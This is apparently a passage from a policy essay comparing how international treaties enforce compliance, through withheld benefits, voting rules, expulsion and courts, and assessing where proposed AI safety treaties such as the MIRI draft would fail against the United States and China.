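Intrusive checks deter some democracies as well as autocracies. The stronger nuclear inspection rules that followed the discovery of Iraq's secret programme are voluntary, and Brazil and Argentina have long declined to accept them. Inspectors under an AI treaty might also learn trade secrets, a risk that Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their plan.

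### Benefits, votes and expulsion

Members do not need a state's consent to withhold benefits from it when it breaks the rules. In a 2005 study, Emilie Hafner-Burton found that governments became less repressive under trade agreements that made market access depend on human rights, but not under agreements that only mentioned human rights as a principle. This is consistent with Nielsen and Simmons's finding that states were not rewarded for ratifying human rights treaties, because those treaties offered nothing that members could take away.

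A threat to withhold benefits works less well when compliance would endanger a ruler. In 2020, after Cambodia's government banned the main opposition party, the EU withdrew trade preferences on about a fifth of the country's exports to the bloc, worth roughly €1 billion a year. The prime minister, Hun Sen, accepted the loss and kept the party banned.

Access to advanced chips could be a much larger benefit. In the earlier example of a company that would earn $3 billion by skipping safety tests and face a $5 billion fine, cheating pays if the chance of getting caught is below 60%. If a breach also cost the company $10 billion in chip supplies, cheating would pay only if that chance were below 20%. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes giving members access to shared computing for approved uses and barring imports of AI services from non-members. Cutting off chips would no longer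 be an effective threat if China learned to make comparable ones itself.

Betül Simsek and Anne van Aaken, who study law and economics, argue that research on compliance has focused on penalties and neglected rewards. Rewards should attract members, whereas penalties may deter governments from joining. But if a government expects to receive the reward whatever it does, the reward gives it no reason to comply.

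Voting rules determine whether a member can block action against itself. Before 1995, a country that lost a dispute under the world trade rules could stop the other members from adopting the ruling. The WTO reversed this, so a ruling now takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. A state accepts this rule when it joins, so its consent is not needed again if it loses a case.

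But the WTO's members still chose its appeal judges by consensus, so any one of them could block appointments. The United States did so from 2017, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear appeals. A losing country can now keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing it, which undoes much of the protection against vetoes over rulings.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it. No member has used this right, perhaps because each fears a demand in return, so there is no direct evidence of how the rule works against a state that resists.

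Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned the next month despite opposition from Russia and China. The procedure kept Russia and China from vetoing the sanctions' return but could not make them enforce the sanctions, which both countries refused to recognise.

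Powerful states often refuse to join a body that can outvote them. The United States and the Soviet Union both insisted on a veto in the Security Council before they would accept the UN Charter. As a compromise, the Montreal Protocol lets a two-thirds majority tighten limits on gases already covered, but only if it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The tighter limits bind even states that voted against them. Members have always reached consensus instead, possibly because they knew a vote was available.

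Suspension and expulsion also don't require the offender's consent. Expelling a state ends its influence over the other members, but it may end the little influence they had over it, as Russia's exclusion from the Council of Europe did. The Commonwealth, an association made up mostly of former British territories, suspended Zimbabwe in 2002 after a violent and flawed election. President Robert Mugabe withdrew the country the following year and stayed in power until 2017.

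Expelling a state from a safety treaty is dangerous if it frees the state from the treaty's limits. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would require a state that leaves to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and would let members act against it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. Suspending a violator's vote and chip supply while keeping its duties in force would avoid rewarding the breach. But no rule can force a government to cooperate in dismantling its own data centres.

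### Courts at home and abroad

A treaty can require its members to let people enforce it in their national courts. A state agrees to this when it ratifies, but a government that can influence its judges can in effect go back on that agreement in cases that matter to it, as Türkiye did in Osman Kavala's.

Courts in other countries can try a state's officials without that state's consent. In 2022 a German court sentenced Anwar Raslan, a former Syrian intelligence officer, to life in prison for crimes against humanity in a Damascus detention centre. No Syrian court would have tried Raslan while Bashar al-Assad was in power. The German court could act only because Raslan had moved to Germany.

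For AI, foreign authorities could act against companies as well as officials. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, wherever the developer is based. That threat matters much more to a company with many European customers than to one that publishes its model for anyone to download and sells nothing in Europe.

Studies of the International Criminal Court conflict on whether personal liability deters the rulers whom a treaty most needs to restrain. Beth Simmons and Allison Danner found in 2010 that governments with weak accountability at home and recent civil violence joined the court readily, perhaps to show opponents that they meant to stop the violence. Terrence Chapman and Stephen Chaudoin found in 2013 that autocracies with weak legal systems and a history of political violence tended to stay out.

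### Where each AI proposal would fail

The table compares the same features across the Council of Europe's AI convention, the MIRI draft and the conditional AI safety treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues. The last is an outline and leaves much to negotiators.

| Feature | Council of Europe AI convention | MIRI draft | Conditional AI safety treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions for entry | None for Council members; most others need an invitation | No political test; members declare their chips within 120 days | None specified |
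| Different duties | Each state chooses how to cover private companies | Same training limits for all, but only the United States and China start on the council | Same rules for all developers above a threshold |
| Exceptions and reservations | One reservation, for federal states; national security exempt | A technical body may allow particular uses, subject to an American or Chinese veto | No exemption for an international laboratory; ideally covers military models |
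| Verification | States report on themselves and review one another | Chip registers, inspectors at data centres, up to 20 surprise inspections of each member a year | Audits by national safety institutes, chip tracking and inspections |
| Benefits to withhold | None | Chips, chipmaking equipment and shared computing | Trade and shared benefits recommended, but no terms |
| Voting | Conference has yet to write its rules | Each council member has a veto; other states have none | None specified |
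| Suspension and penalties | Conference may restrict a state that the Council has expelled | Loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, force | None specified |
| National enforcement | States must provide remedies and independent oversight | States must punish banned research | States must pause development that their institutes judge too dangerous |

A government could evade the convention by classing a surveillance system as a matter of national security. Even if it didn't, the worst it would face is a critical finding from other governments, and it could leave with three months' notice. The convention's best protection is therefore the right of people in each country to complain, which depends on that country's institutions.

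The MIRI draft would be very strict for most states. If a small country hid a cluster, it could lose its remaining chips and face sanctions, and the other members could sabotage or bomb the site as a last resort. The United States and China could also amend the treaty without the other members' agreement. Some governments would probably refuse to join on those terms, even if they shared the aim.

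The MIRI draft treaty is weakest against the two countries it most needs to restrain. A surprise inspection requires consensus in the executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues model the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. Their draft also gives the inspected state a say in who the inspectors are.

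Intelligence agencies would provide some protection, because each country would keep watching the other and would receive everything the technical body learned. A member with credible evidence of a dangerous project could also act without the council's permission. But bombing a Chinese or American data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, so neither government could rely on that threat. Scher and colleagues say the council reflects geopolitical realities, and without a veto neither country would be likely to join.

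Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which safety institutes would choose the threshold, test models during development and have access to their inner workings. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, its government would have to pause the project. Private auditors would check each company's security and safety culture, and cloud firms would identify their customers and report how much computing those customers used.

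This arrangement would fail if the government wanted the model. Scholefield and colleagues expect that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own countries, and would need to accept one another's results. A Chinese or American institute could then approve a model that its own government considered vital. An international inspectorate, which they think might reduce suspicion, could find a hidden data centre but might miss a lenient test. Leniency would be easier to detect if each institute let testers from a rival country repeat a sample of its evaluations, but each government would have to trust those testers with commercial and perhaps military secrets.

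### Do strict treaties keep autocracies out?

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that strict rules need not drive away the countries that matter most. McBride and Thierer expect such rules to drive away China, but China is one of the convention's 193 members, as are Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia, even though it sends inspectors to military and industrial sites. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and slightly fewer members. The chemical treaty also restricts its members' trade in certain chemicals with outsiders, which gives governments with a chemical industry a reason to join. But AI may be a harder case, because many governments had concluded by the 1990s that chemical weapons were of little military use, and few think that of AI.

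Human rights treaties provide contrary evidence. An optional protocol to the UN torture convention lets foreign experts visit prisons and police stations without asking permission each time. About 95 states have joined it, compared with about 175 in the convention. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia have not joined, and neither has the United States. Several autocracies joined and then obstructed visits. The experts suspended visits to Azerbaijan in 2014 and Rwanda in 2017 because officials had denied them proper access. They also abandoned a visit to Australia after two state governments refused to cooperate, so joining does not guarantee access even in a democracy.

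In the environmental treaties that Bernauer and colleagues studied, monitoring and enforcement seem to do little to deter either democracies or autocracies from joining, although specific targets do. Together with the other cases, this suggests that autocracies avoid outside scrutiny of how they treat their own people, rather than strict treaties in general. They seem to tolerate a good deal of scrutiny when it also applies to rivals they fear or comes with trade they want.

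Membership could also grow before the rules become strict. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adding limits as governments become more willing to accept them. This would make it easier for China to join at the start, but it would also give companies time to accumulate chips and governments time to hide them. Requiring early members to register their chips at the outset would help, since that information would be harder to collect later.

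China and the United States both accept chemical weapons inspectors, but neither lets its people bring individual complaints to the committees that oversee UN human rights treaties. A strict AI safety treaty with both countries therefore seems more achievable than a strict rights treaty, provided that each can inspect the other. The United States would probably seek the same right to refuse an inspection that its chemical weapons law gives the president, and China would then have good reason to demand one too.
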